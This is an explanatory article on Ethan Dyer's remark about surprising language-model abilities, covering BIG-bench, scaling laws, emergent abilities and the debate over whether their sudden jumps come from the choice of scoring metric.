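# Ethan Dyer's remark "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised" and the dispute over emergent abilities in language models

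## What Ethan Dyer said, and the test he was talking about

Ethan Dyer, then a computer scientist at Google Research, said, "Despite trying to expect surprises, I'm surprised at the things these models can do." He was talking about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The journalist Stephen Ornes quoted him in *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models*, published in Quanta Magazine on 16 March 2023. Dyer had helped to organise a large test of such models, the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, or BIG-bench. On some of its tasks, small models failed completely and large ones succeeded. Researchers call such abilities "emergent", and they have disagreed ever since about how real the pattern is. Shorter versions of Dyer's sentence that end in "by language models" are paraphrases.

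### Language models and scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a single digit. During training, the network predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the training process adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to make the correct token more likely. The model writes by repeatedly predicting a token and adding it to the text. To use it for another task, people phrase the task as a text for the model to continue, which is called prompting. The prompt often starts with a few worked examples. Prompting does not change the parameters.

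The number of parameters is a common measure of a model's size. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion, its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the largest version of Google's PaLM had 540 billion. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, made this growth practical because it processes all the words of a passage at once, while older designs processed them one by one.

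Researchers judge a model's predictions by its loss, which is high when the model gave little probability to the tokens that actually came next. They average it over a large sample of text. Loss falls with scale in a very regular way. If x stands for the number of parameters or the amount of training data, then over long stretches

L ∝ 1/x^α

where the exponent α is a fixed number, typically between 0 and 1. With an exponent of 0.1, to take an example, ten times as much data cuts the loss by about a fifth, and the next tenfold increase cuts what remains by a fifth again. This regularity is a scaling law. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, cite curves of this sort that span more than seven orders of magnitude.

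Dyer himself worked on why such laws hold. In *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) treat the possible inputs to a network as points on a smooth surface with d dimensions. The network handles a new input by interpolating from the nearest training examples. With D examples, the typical distance to the nearest one shrinks as 1/D^(1/d), so halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples, and α is inversely proportional to d. Much the same reasoning covers parameters, since a network with more of them can divide the surface into smaller regions. When the size of the network limits performance and the data keep growing, the loss instead approaches a floor, and the remaining gap closes as 1/D whatever the dataset. The team tested the predicted relationship between α and d on networks that learned to imitate another network, and the exponents followed the expected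 line. The match was less clear for image-recognition networks on standard datasets.

A model's loss is an average over text, and film plots told in emojis are a tiny share of what people write. A model could therefore master them, or keep failing at them, without any visible change in its loss. The training objective also doesn't contain a list of tasks to learn. Wei and colleagues point out that the tasks people pose by prompting were never explicitly part of training, and that we probably do not know everything a given model can do.

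In hindsight, it is less strange that such skills appear at all. Only a reader who can multiply or who remembers the answer can predict the token that follows "17 × 24 =", so training a model to predict text sometimes pushes it to acquire a skill. We still can't predict from this which skills a particular model will have, or at what size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed".

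### BIG-bench and the film emojis

GPT-3, released in 2020, had a similar structure to earlier models and was mainly larger, yet it could pick up a new task from a few demonstrations in the prompt. The 2025 paper *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* treats this as an early example of how capabilities can arise without warning even while the loss follows a predictable scaling law.

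In the same year, Dyer and others at Google Research predicted that language models would have transformative effects, but could not say what they would be. They asked the research community for difficult and diverse tasks that would show the limits of what a model could do. The project's name plays on the "imitation game", Alan Turing's test of whether a computer could answer questions convincingly enough to pass for a person. According to Quanta Magazine, the organisers were especially interested in cases where a model suddenly gained an ability that had been completely absent before.

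Quanta Magazine's February 2024 follow-up, *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, reports that 450 researchers contributed 204 tasks. The project's abstract, on Google Research's profile page *Ethan S Dyer*, instead gives 207 tasks and over 400 authors from 132 institutions. The subjects included linguistics, childhood development, common-sense reasoning, physics, social bias and software development. The organisers tried the tasks on OpenAI's GPT models and on two kinds of Google model, one of which uses only some of its parameters for any given token. The models ranged in size from millions to hundreds of billions of parameters. Human experts also did the tasks to provide a baseline.

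BIG-bench concentrated on abilities that people believed to be beyond the models of the day. Small models score close to zero on many tasks of this kind, so the benchmark is a good place to watch an ability appear, but a poor sample for estimating how often abilities appear suddenly across everything a model might do. The models also mostly did badly on the test that surprised Dyer. Their scores rose with size, but the abstract describes them as poor both in absolute terms and compared with the human experts.

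Ornes opened his article with one of the tasks, a prompt that showed a row of emojis and asked which film they described. One of the simplest models replied that it was "a movie about a man who is a man who is a man". Models of medium complexity guessed *The Emoji Movie*. The most complex one correctly answered *Finding Nemo* on its first guess.

It is a good example to open with, and as evidence it is slight: a single prompt, with the models identified only by their rough complexity. The middle answer is the interesting one. *The Emoji Movie* is wrong, but it is a film title, and the small model had not got that far. A marker who accepts only the correct title would score the three answers 0, 0 and 1, and would see a leap where a reader of the answers sees some progress at each step. (With multiple-choice answers, the improvement on this task was in fact more gradual.)

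### Dyer's work on scale

The remark means more because Dyer had spent years asking what larger models could be relied on to do. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2021), colleagues at Google, tried in their seminar *The role of scale in deep neural networks* to distinguish the problems that scale alone can solve from those that need new ideas. Dyer returned to this question in *When is Scale Enough?* at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, starting from linear models, which are simple enough to analyse fully and still behave like realistic networks in many respects.

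Making a model larger did not always fix its failures. In one study listed on Dyer's Google Research profile, researchers tested whether a model that had learned from short problems could solve longer ones of the same type. Ordinary additional training left large deficiencies regardless of the model's size. Results improved dramatically when the researchers changed the prompt to show the model some examples and ask it to write out the steps of a solution before the answer. So a model could fail a test because of how it was prompted, even when the ability was within reach.

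The project closest in time to his remark was Minerva, a language model for mathematics and science. Announcing it in *Minerva*, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) wrote that many people thought solving math and science problems would take significant advances in network design, access to outside tools, or perhaps a deeper change of approach. Minerva had none of these. The team took PaLM and trained it further on 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages with mathematical notation, keeping the formulas that ordinary text cleaning strips out. They prompted it with step-by-step solutions, had it produce many solutions to each question, and took the most common final answer. It scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of high-school competition-level problems, compared with a previous best published result of 6.9%.

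| Test | Minerva | Best earlier published result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (high-school competition problems) | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| MMLU-STEM (high-school and college science and mathematics) | 75% | 55% |
| GSM8k (grade-school word problems) | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| OCWCourses (college and graduate problems) | 30.8% | none |

The team checked how often Minerva reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In a smaller version with 62 billion parameters, this happened in under 8% of the solutions on MATH. Minerva's result on MATH is a fair example of experts' expectations turning out too low. It is weaker evidence that size by itself produces sudden abilities, because the team had also changed the training data and the method of answering.

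Wei and colleagues, whose paper gave "emergent abilities" their usual definition, also thank Dyer for discussion and comments on the manuscript. His later papers cover other subjects. The author index entry *Ethan Dyer* lists three from 2024, on Google's Gemini 1.5 models, on training models with solutions they generated themselves, and on testing how well models use very long texts.

### Dyer's words and Ornes's

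The explanation that follows Dyer's quotation in the article is Ornes's, though it is easy to mistake for Dyer's. Ornes wrote that the behaviour is surprising because the models supposedly have a single directive, to predict what comes next in a text. He added that computer scientists had expected larger models to do better at known tasks, but not to handle so many new ones so suddenly.

Dyer's remark is narrower: it is about what the models can do, not how abruptly they came to do it, how large they were or how they work inside. A person could be just as surprised by an ability that had grown steadily, if nobody had thought to look for it. The phrase "trying to expect surprises" almost literally describes BIG-bench, whose abstract says one aim is to "prepare for disruptive new model capabilities". On that reading, he expected surprises but was still surprised by what they were.

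Ornes quotes Dyer only once more, after mentioning the organisers' interest in abilities that arrive suddenly: "How we understand these sharp transitions is a great research question." This time Dyer does address suddenness. He treats the transitions as real and their explanation as unknown, a common enough position in March 2023, before a group at Stanford argued that the scoring had produced most of them. He doesn't mention danger or make a forecast in either remark. The worries about harm in the article come mainly from Deep Ganguli, a computer scientist at the AI company Anthropic.

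Dyer gave physicists a drier account of his view the same month in *Lessons from scale in large language models and quantitative reasoning*, an invited talk at the American Physical Society's March 2023 meeting. Some measures, he said, improve by "remarkably robust" power laws over many orders of magnitude, while "other capabilities remain difficult to extrapolate". The talk is clearer than the magazine quotation about what he thought was predictable. He thought average error was predictable, and had helped to develop a theory of why, but he had no such law for some specific abilities.

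## The results behind the surprise: abilities that appeared only in large models

By the time Dyer told physicists that some capabilities were hard to extrapolate, such capabilities already had a name. Wei and colleagues had defined an emergent ability as one that is "not present in smaller models" but appears in larger ones. They wrote that nobody could therefore have predicted the ability simply by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

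The chart for an emergent ability plots each model's score on a task against the compute used to train it, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). Scores stay close to what random guessing would earn until compute reaches some threshold, then rise well above that level. Guessing earns 25% on questions with four options, and almost nothing when the model has to write out the answer itself. Wei and colleagues compared the change to a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as water freezing.

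### Arithmetic, word meanings and written-out steps

Arithmetic is the standard example. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, tested versions of the model on sets of 2,000 random problems, posed in plain English ("What is 48 plus 76?"), and accepted only exactly correct answers. The version with 13 billion parameters solved two-digit sums about half the time and every other type of problem less than 10% of the time. The full model, with 175 billion, solved 80% of three-digit additions, 94% of three-digit subtractions and 29% of two-digit multiplications. OpenAI's researchers found only 17 of their 2,000 three-digit additions in the training data, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. Its mistakes also often came from failing to carry a 1, as one would expect if it were attempting the calculation.

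Wei and colleagues used a similar BIG-bench test that combines three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication. The scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose at about 2·10^22 FLOPs (13 billion parameters). The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10^23 FLOPs (68 billion parameters).

The threshold depends on what accuracy counts as success. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) reports that GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit addition was under 1% for every model below 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Wei and colleagues say the ability emerges in the 13-billion model, but most of the rise comes after it. No GPT-3 model falls between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the larger one took about 14 times as much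 compute to train, so these results don't show whether accuracy jumped at one point in that gap or climbed steadily across it.

The Word in Context test is a better example of experts being wrong. It asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50%. GPT-3 scored 49.4% at full size, and rephrasing the question in several ways did not help. OpenAI's researchers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without that change. The 62-billion-parameter version learned from the same amount of text but did not beat chance, so size is the most likely explanation.

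Some techniques for using a model also worked only at large scale. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight examples in the prompt, each with its intermediate steps written out. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The example answer works out that the cans hold six balls, then adds five and six. The model was then asked about a cafeteria that starts with 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 when its examples gave only final answers. When the examples included the steps, it wrote out its own and answered 9.

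The method helped only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models produced "fluent but illogical" steps and did worse than when they answered directly. Wei and Tay (2022) report in *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* that the largest PaLM solved 57% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with the method. The steps seem to matter. When Wei, Wang and colleagues had a model write a row of dots instead of the steps, or put the reasoning after the answer, the score was about the same as with no reasoning.

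| Ability | First seen in | Parameters | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, after training to write out intermediate results | LaMDA | 40 million | 9·10^19 |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2·10^22 |
| Word problems with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1·10^23 |
| 4- and 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3·10^23 |
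| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5·10^24 |

These thresholds, from Wei and colleagues, span more than four orders of magnitude in compute, so what counts as "large" depends on the task and the method. The thresholds are also approximate. In Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and his co-author Rishi Bommasani say that chain-of-thought prompting starts to help at 10^22 FLOPs, a tenth of the figure in their own paper.

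Single skills can jump even as average error falls smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, which is less predictable from day to day than as a seasonal average. The comparison makes the combination plausible, but it doesn't explain why a skill would jump instead of improving gradually. Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem with many sequential steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out, and that a test of general knowledge may need enough parameters to store the facts. They don't consider these intuitions a compelling general explanation.

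### How many abilities jumped

Quanta Magazine reports that the BIG-bench researchers found "breakthroughs", meaning rapid jumps in performance at some threshold of scale, on about 5% of the tasks, or roughly ten of 204. On others, scores improved smoothly or did not improve at all.

Wei and colleagues found a much larger share. They sorted 210 BIG-bench tasks by the shape of their curves and listed them all in an appendix. The lists add up as follows.

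| How scores changed with scale | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then a rise with GPT-3 or LaMDA | 25 | 12% |
| Near chance, then a rise only with PaLM | 42 | 20% |
| Smooth improvement | 58 | 28% |
| No model better than chance | 45 | 21% |
| None of these | 40 | 19% |

The last row includes 27 tasks on which models beat chance but size made no clear difference, and five on which larger models did worse.

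By this count 67 tasks, or 32%, were emergent. Without PaLM the share is 12%, so PaLM accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 32%. The rest probably comes from the criterion for emergence. Two of the paper's co-authors classified the curves by judgement, and they acknowledge that "near-random" is open to interpretation. The BIG-bench researchers instead calculated a "breakthroughness" score, as Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) explain in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models: A Survey*. The two methods can give different results for the same task. For example, a periodic table task had high breakthroughness, but Wei and colleagues list it as improving smoothly.

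Arithmetic is an odd choice as the standard example of emergence, because BIG-bench tasks tagged as arithmetic or mathematics were emergent relatively rarely. Five versions of a "simple arithmetic" task are listed as improving smoothly, while "modified arithmetic" is listed as emergent. The task called just "arithmetic" is among the remaining tasks, with a note that it emerged at 1 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent.

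Ornes's article also says that recent investigations had revealed "hundreds" of emergent abilities, and then credits Bommasani with helping to compile a list of "dozens". "Dozens" fits the paper. The closest match for "hundreds" is a list of only 137 that Wei published separately, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*. That total was public before Ornes's article appeared, since it is reported in The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models*, a news story that refers to 2023 as still to come. The 137 consist of the same 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 subjects from a set of multiple-choice exams called MMLU, seven tasks from other papers and 12 techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting. This count is generous, because it treats high-school and professional psychology as two abilities, and does the same with high-school and college biology.

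A higher score also doesn't guarantee that a model has gained the skill the task is named after. The task "geometric shapes" asks which shape a set of drawing commands produces, and only the largest PaLM beat chance on it. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) points out that whenever the commands include exactly three "L" commands, which draw straight lines, the answer is "triangle". PaLM may not have used this shortcut, but a model could raise its score by learning it without being able to picture any shape.

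### Size was not the only cause

PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-bench tasks where the larger GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) did not. One task was guessing films from emojis, and others involved anachronisms, metaphors, logic puzzles and questions in Persian. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM benefited from better training data, with more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and from design details such as splitting numbers into single digits. They could not test these explanations separately because training a new model for each would have cost too much.

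According to the paper's table, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model trained on 780 billion tokens and GPT-3 on 300 billion, so they used almost the same compute, 2.9·10^23 FLOPs against 3.1·10^23. PaLM outperformed GPT-3 with fewer parameters but far more text, so comparing parameters alone can overstate its advantage. LaMDA is the stronger comparison because it used nearly twice PaLM's compute and still scored near chance.

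Once researchers know an ability is possible, they often find a way to get it from a smaller model. Training a model on tasks phrased as instructions at first seemed to help only at 68 billion parameters or more. Another team then got similar results from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design. The size needed to do well on exams has fallen even further. In 2022, Wei and colleagues reported that models of around 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing on the MMLU exam. By 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini had scored above 60% with 3.8 billion, according to Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance*.

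The same model can also score very differently depending on the prompt. The full GPT-3 solved 34% of three-digit additions when it saw no examples, 66% after one and 80% after several. Testing it only without examples would have produced a much lower curve, so a threshold applies only to a particular combination of model, data and prompt.

For this reason Wei and colleagues suggested studying emergence in relation to other measures, including loss, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) did this for three of the BIG-bench tasks, using models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at successive stages of training. The scores still had a clear tipping point when plotted against loss. The study left out a fourth task, on figures of speech, because its test set was too small to give stable results.

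### Warnings about the scoring

Wei and colleagues had already warned that some jumps might come from how answers were scored. Their example was exact string match, which gives credit only for a fully correct answer and would score the three emoji answers 0, 0 and 1. An answer with four of five digits correct gets no credit, so steady progress on long answers could look like a sudden jump.

The question format also matters. Quanta Magazine reports more gradual improvement on the multiple-choice version of the emoji task. This makes sense, because to pick *Finding Nemo* from a list, a model only has to rank it above the other options, rather than above every other possible answer. Improvement isn't always gradual on multiple-choice tasks, though. MMLU and Word in Context both offer fixed options, and Wei and colleagues cite them as evidence that all-or-nothing marking of written answers can't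 be the full explanation.

They also looked for progress that the scores might not reflect by measuring LaMDA's cross-entropy loss on six emergent tasks. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. If that probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and then to 1 in 100, the loss falls by about 2.3 each time, but the model still almost always writes something else and scores zero. On all six tasks, the loss improved among the small models while their scores stayed near chance.

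The small models were changing in ways the scores didn't show, but not all of that change was progress towards the answer. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss fell for the wrong options as well as the right one, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses for the right and wrong options separated only at about the scale where accuracy rose. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent at that point. Wei and colleagues concluded that the loss didn't explain the jumps or let them predict where one would occur.

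The evidence was mixed on whether the jumps persisted when models received partial credit. The BIG-bench researchers had seen abrupt jumps disappear under smoother metrics, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. But when Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with every metric BIG-bench supplied, including several that reward partly correct answers, the jumps remained.

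## The argument that the jumps come from the scoring, and the replies

In April 2023, a month after Dyer's remark appeared, three computer scientists at Stanford University argued that the models had improved steadily and that researchers' choice of metric made the improvement look sudden (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*). Others had already warned that all-or-nothing marking could have this effect. The Stanford group built a mathematical model of the effect and tested its predictions.

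### How steady progress can look like a jump

The model starts from a scaling law. Suppose the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of parameters N, where c and a are positive constants:

loss = (c/N)^a

The loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the model gives to the correct token, so

p = e^(−loss)

and p rises smoothly towards 1 as models grow. Now take a task whose answer is k tokens long, such as a sum with a k-digit result. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the model earns credit under exact string match with probability p^k. Token edit distance instead counts how many tokens someone would have to change, add or delete to correct the answer, which comes to about k(1 − p). For a five-token answer:

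| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Exact string match (p^5) | Token edit distance (5(1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Longer answers exaggerate the effect. At p = 0.8, a model gets 80% of one-token answers right but only 11% of ten-token answers.

Even so, p^k traces a steep but smooth S-shaped curve. Schaeffer and colleagues add two conditions that make it look like a sudden jump. The first is a small test, which can miss low scores. With only 20 questions, a model whose true score is 3% gets zero about half the time. The second is a shortage of large models. If nobody has trained a model between p = 0.5 and p = 0.95, the chart goes straight from 3% to 77%.

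Multiple-choice questions need a separate explanation because the answer is a single choice. The usual metric gives 1 if the model's most probable option is correct and 0 otherwise. Suppose three successively larger models give the correct option on a two-option question probabilities of 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. They score 0, 0 and 1. Their Brier scores, which for two options are the squared difference between that probability and 1, would be 0.30, 0.26 and 0.24, where lower is better.

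Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors are not independent, and they describe one step of their derivation as "an approximation that would make most mathematicians cry". The edit-distance formula still holds, because the average number of wrong tokens is the same whether or not errors cluster, but the exact-match formula fails when they do. If a model got either every digit right or every digit wrong, it would score 80% at p = 0.8, rather than the 33% the formula gives, and exact match would not create a jump. How much the metric distorts the curve therefore has to be measured.

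### Rescoring GPT-3

The group tested four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. Each prompt included two worked examples. For answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose sharply at the largest size. When the group scored the same outputs by edit distance, the improvement was steady. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts, so the independence assumption was not badly wrong here.

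This is their best evidence, because only the scoring changed, but no model in the set has between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The results therefore can't establish smooth progress across that range, any more than earlier results could establish a jump. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci also object that the charts of the larger test plot accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from 10% to nearly 100% look modest.

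They also question edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. An answer of 2724 is wrong by 7,000 but needs only one token changed. In its February 2024 article on the dispute, Quanta Magazine defended partial credit by saying that 376 is a much better answer to 100 plus 278 than −9.34. But edit distance does not measure how close two numbers are, and would give 978 the same credit as 376.

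Jason Wei, who had compiled the list of 137 emergent abilities, made a more basic objection. He argued that only the right answer matters for abilities like arithmetic, so the earlier reports were sound. He is right about what users need, which makes the Stanford group's case against sharpness weaker than its case against unpredictability. A sharp rise in correct answers can still be predictable. If p follows a regular curve in small models, a researcher can extend the curve, raise it to the power k and forecast the exact-match score of a larger model.

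### BIG-bench, LaMDA and jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query most of the other models, so they used published BIG-bench results. They reasoned that a real change in a model should appear under any reasonable metric. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they calculated an emergence score by dividing the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change in results from one model size to the next. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Among the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, over 92% appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the all-or-nothing multiple-choice grade. That figure would be more informative alongside the share of all tasks that use those two metrics, since a very common metric will appear in most jumps whatever causes them.

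The cutoff for the emergence score is also open to dispute. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci say the group required a score above 100, but they think scores from 20 to 100 could reasonably count too. In their example, four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, which looks like a jump but gets an emergence score of only 8.5. That is below even their suggested range, so the example mainly shows that the formula works poorly with only a few models.

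Schaeffer and colleagues note that with so many combinations of task, metric and model family to search, a few would probably look emergent by chance. They put the number at about a million, although their own figures (220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families) multiply to 88,000.

Wei and colleagues had pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests. In reply, the Stanford group took tasks on which LaMDA models' scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared.

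Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University disputed this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They pointed out that a Brier score can improve without any progress on the questions. On a four-option test, with the squared errors added up across the options, a model that always puts full confidence in option A scores 1.5 on average. A model that always spreads its confidence evenly scores 0.75, which is much better because lower scores are better, but its answers are just as unrelated to the questions. Du and colleagues estimated that only the largest LaMDA model beat the even spread on the rescored tasks. They had to infer how the Stanford group had scaled its scores, but the estimate fits Wei and colleagues' loss measurements on LaMDA. The Brier-score result therefore doesn't settle whether the jumps on multiple-choice tasks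 come from the scoring.

The Stanford group also deliberately produced jumps in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of them. In networks that compress a picture and then reconstruct it, the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the group instead counted the pictures reconstructed with an error below a chosen cutoff, the curve jumped. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when the group gave credit only for getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can turn smooth progress into a jump, but not that this happened in any particular language model.

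Schaeffer and colleagues were more careful than their title suggests. They wrote that "some previously claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages", and said they were not denying that language models could have such abilities. They had no access to PaLM, so they could not rescore the outputs behind most of the BIG-bench jumps that Wei and colleagues had counted.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the abilities were "still unpredictable" in one sense, because the paper does not explain how to predict when a score will jump, or under which metrics. The mathematical model partly answers this by showing that all-or-nothing metrics will exaggerate progress, especially on long answers. But it can't predict the size at which scores on a particular task will jump unless someone already knows how p changes with size on that task.

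Schaeffer's own later work supports Li. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe a 2024 study by Schaeffer and others that covered five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy on such questions depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Each step in converting the model's raw probabilities into a score weakened the relationship with scale.

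Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, praised the way the paper broke tasks into steps but told Quanta Magazine, "We can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He said some discontinuities remained under continuous metrics and on tasks that require only one step. Most later research has tested that claim.

### Jumps that survive smoother scoring

Du and colleagues also plotted scores against loss for twelve other datasets, using models trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight, performance improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exams and two of mathematical word problems, models stayed at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2. Models of different sizes with the same loss performed about the same. On the exams, the threshold remained when the team measured the probability of the correct option, which is continuous.

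Scores climbed gradually after the threshold, so the change is more a bend in the curve than a jump. It is still hard to forecast, because the flat scores before the threshold don't indicate that improvement is coming.

The threshold doesn't carry over to models with different training data. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe an experiment by Elhady and others (2025), who further trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on Basque, one with some English mixed in. Both became equally good at predicting Basque text. But only the copy trained with some English improved suddenly on Basque test questions, gaining eight points between training steps 2,000 and 4,000.

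Some tasks may be impossible for a network with too few layers. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied chains such as "a = 3. b = a. c = b. c = ?", in which the model has to follow each link to reach the answer. Under simplifying assumptions, Muşat proved that a chain with D links needs at least log₃(2D) layers, which means three layers for five links and five for fifty. In experiments with networks of one to eight layers, later links needed more layers. The networks also failed to learn even three-link chains unless training rewarded the intermediate links. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) also found, for another kind of task, that the depth required in theory closely matched the depth networks needed in practice.

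Muşat calls this a "very strong counterargument" to the mirage claim. It shows that a real threshold can exist whatever the metric, but the minimum number of layers grows so slowly that it can't explain most of the reported jumps. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model already had 24 layers, far more than the formula requires for any chain that would fit in a prompt.

Chance during training may also explain some of the jumps. A network starts with random parameters, and researchers usually train only one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their starting parameters and the order of their training data. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that could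 add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share that could rose fairly steadily with size. A chart with one network per size could show a jump or a smooth rise, depending on which runs the researchers happened to plot.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of loss, so exact-match scoring had not created them. There was also a real threshold, well below the number of layers at which most runs succeeded. No single-layer network succeeded, and the first successes appeared at three layers.

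To test larger models, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer of a 500-million-parameter model, then retrained it 80 times on news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, some copies scored near zero and others scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. Much of this split arose because the copies near zero had not learned the multiple-choice format and so could not give a valid answer. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time.

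Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for what changes inside a model at such a moment. Attention is the part of a transformer that determines how much each earlier token counts towards the next prediction. The team used the Pythia models, whose developers saved copies at many points in training, with ten random starts at each of five sizes. On a task of copying a repeated string, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The rise coincided with new attention patterns, such as one that gave weight to the token to be copied. When the team inserted those patterns into the earlier copy, that copy gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the task earlier on average, and at the two largest sizes all ten runs learned it.

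Probability is a continuous measure, so this is good evidence that the choice of metric doesn't fully explain the jumps. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures during training. But both findings concern jumps during training, while the original dispute was about jumps between models of different sizes. The largest Pythia model in the experiment also had only 410 million parameters, less than 1/400 of GPT-3's total.

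Performance looks much smoother in large surveys of finished models. Sun and Wang (2025) analysed two sets of public results, covering 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci. This is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' results, because averaging over thousands of models would hide a jump in any one of them.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists with a different metric, with questions of similar difficulty and with other prompts, then looking for a mechanism inside the model that explains it.

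### Whether a jump is emergence at all

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who study complex systems, argue in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) that the mechanism is essential to calling an ability emergent, and that neither a sudden rise in a score nor an observer's surprise is enough. In physics, the word applies when a system can be described in simpler terms. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows from its pressure and density without tracking each molecule. This definition doesn't require the change to be abrupt.

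Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions for emergence, at least some of which should hold: a new internal organisation that comes with scale, a rapid phase change, compressed internal representations, a new set of basic elements for encoding regularities, and the ability to use what was learned on one task to solve others. For a language model, the evidence would have to come from inside the network. One candidate is a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves, which formed an internal representation of the board. Krakauer and colleagues consider even this unproven, because a later study found that the representation might be a large collection of rules of thumb.

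They also explain how a jump could occur without emergence. A computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last missing part, and then work immediately. The improvement is sudden, but the program has gained no new principle of organisation.

This is a fair criticism of how Wei and colleagues used the word, and it also applies to the Stanford group, since both sides relied on charts of scores. The criticism doesn't affect whether anyone could have predicted the ability.

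### Forecasting a score before training

Researchers have improved forecasts of task scores, mostly by measuring progress that pass-or-fail tests miss. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe a method by Hu and others (2023) in which a small model attempts each problem so many times that even a tiny success rate can be measured. Hu and others tested it only on models of up to 2.4 billion parameters. Snell and others (2024) gave small models extra training on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without that training. Their forecasts extended to about four times the scale of the models they had tested.

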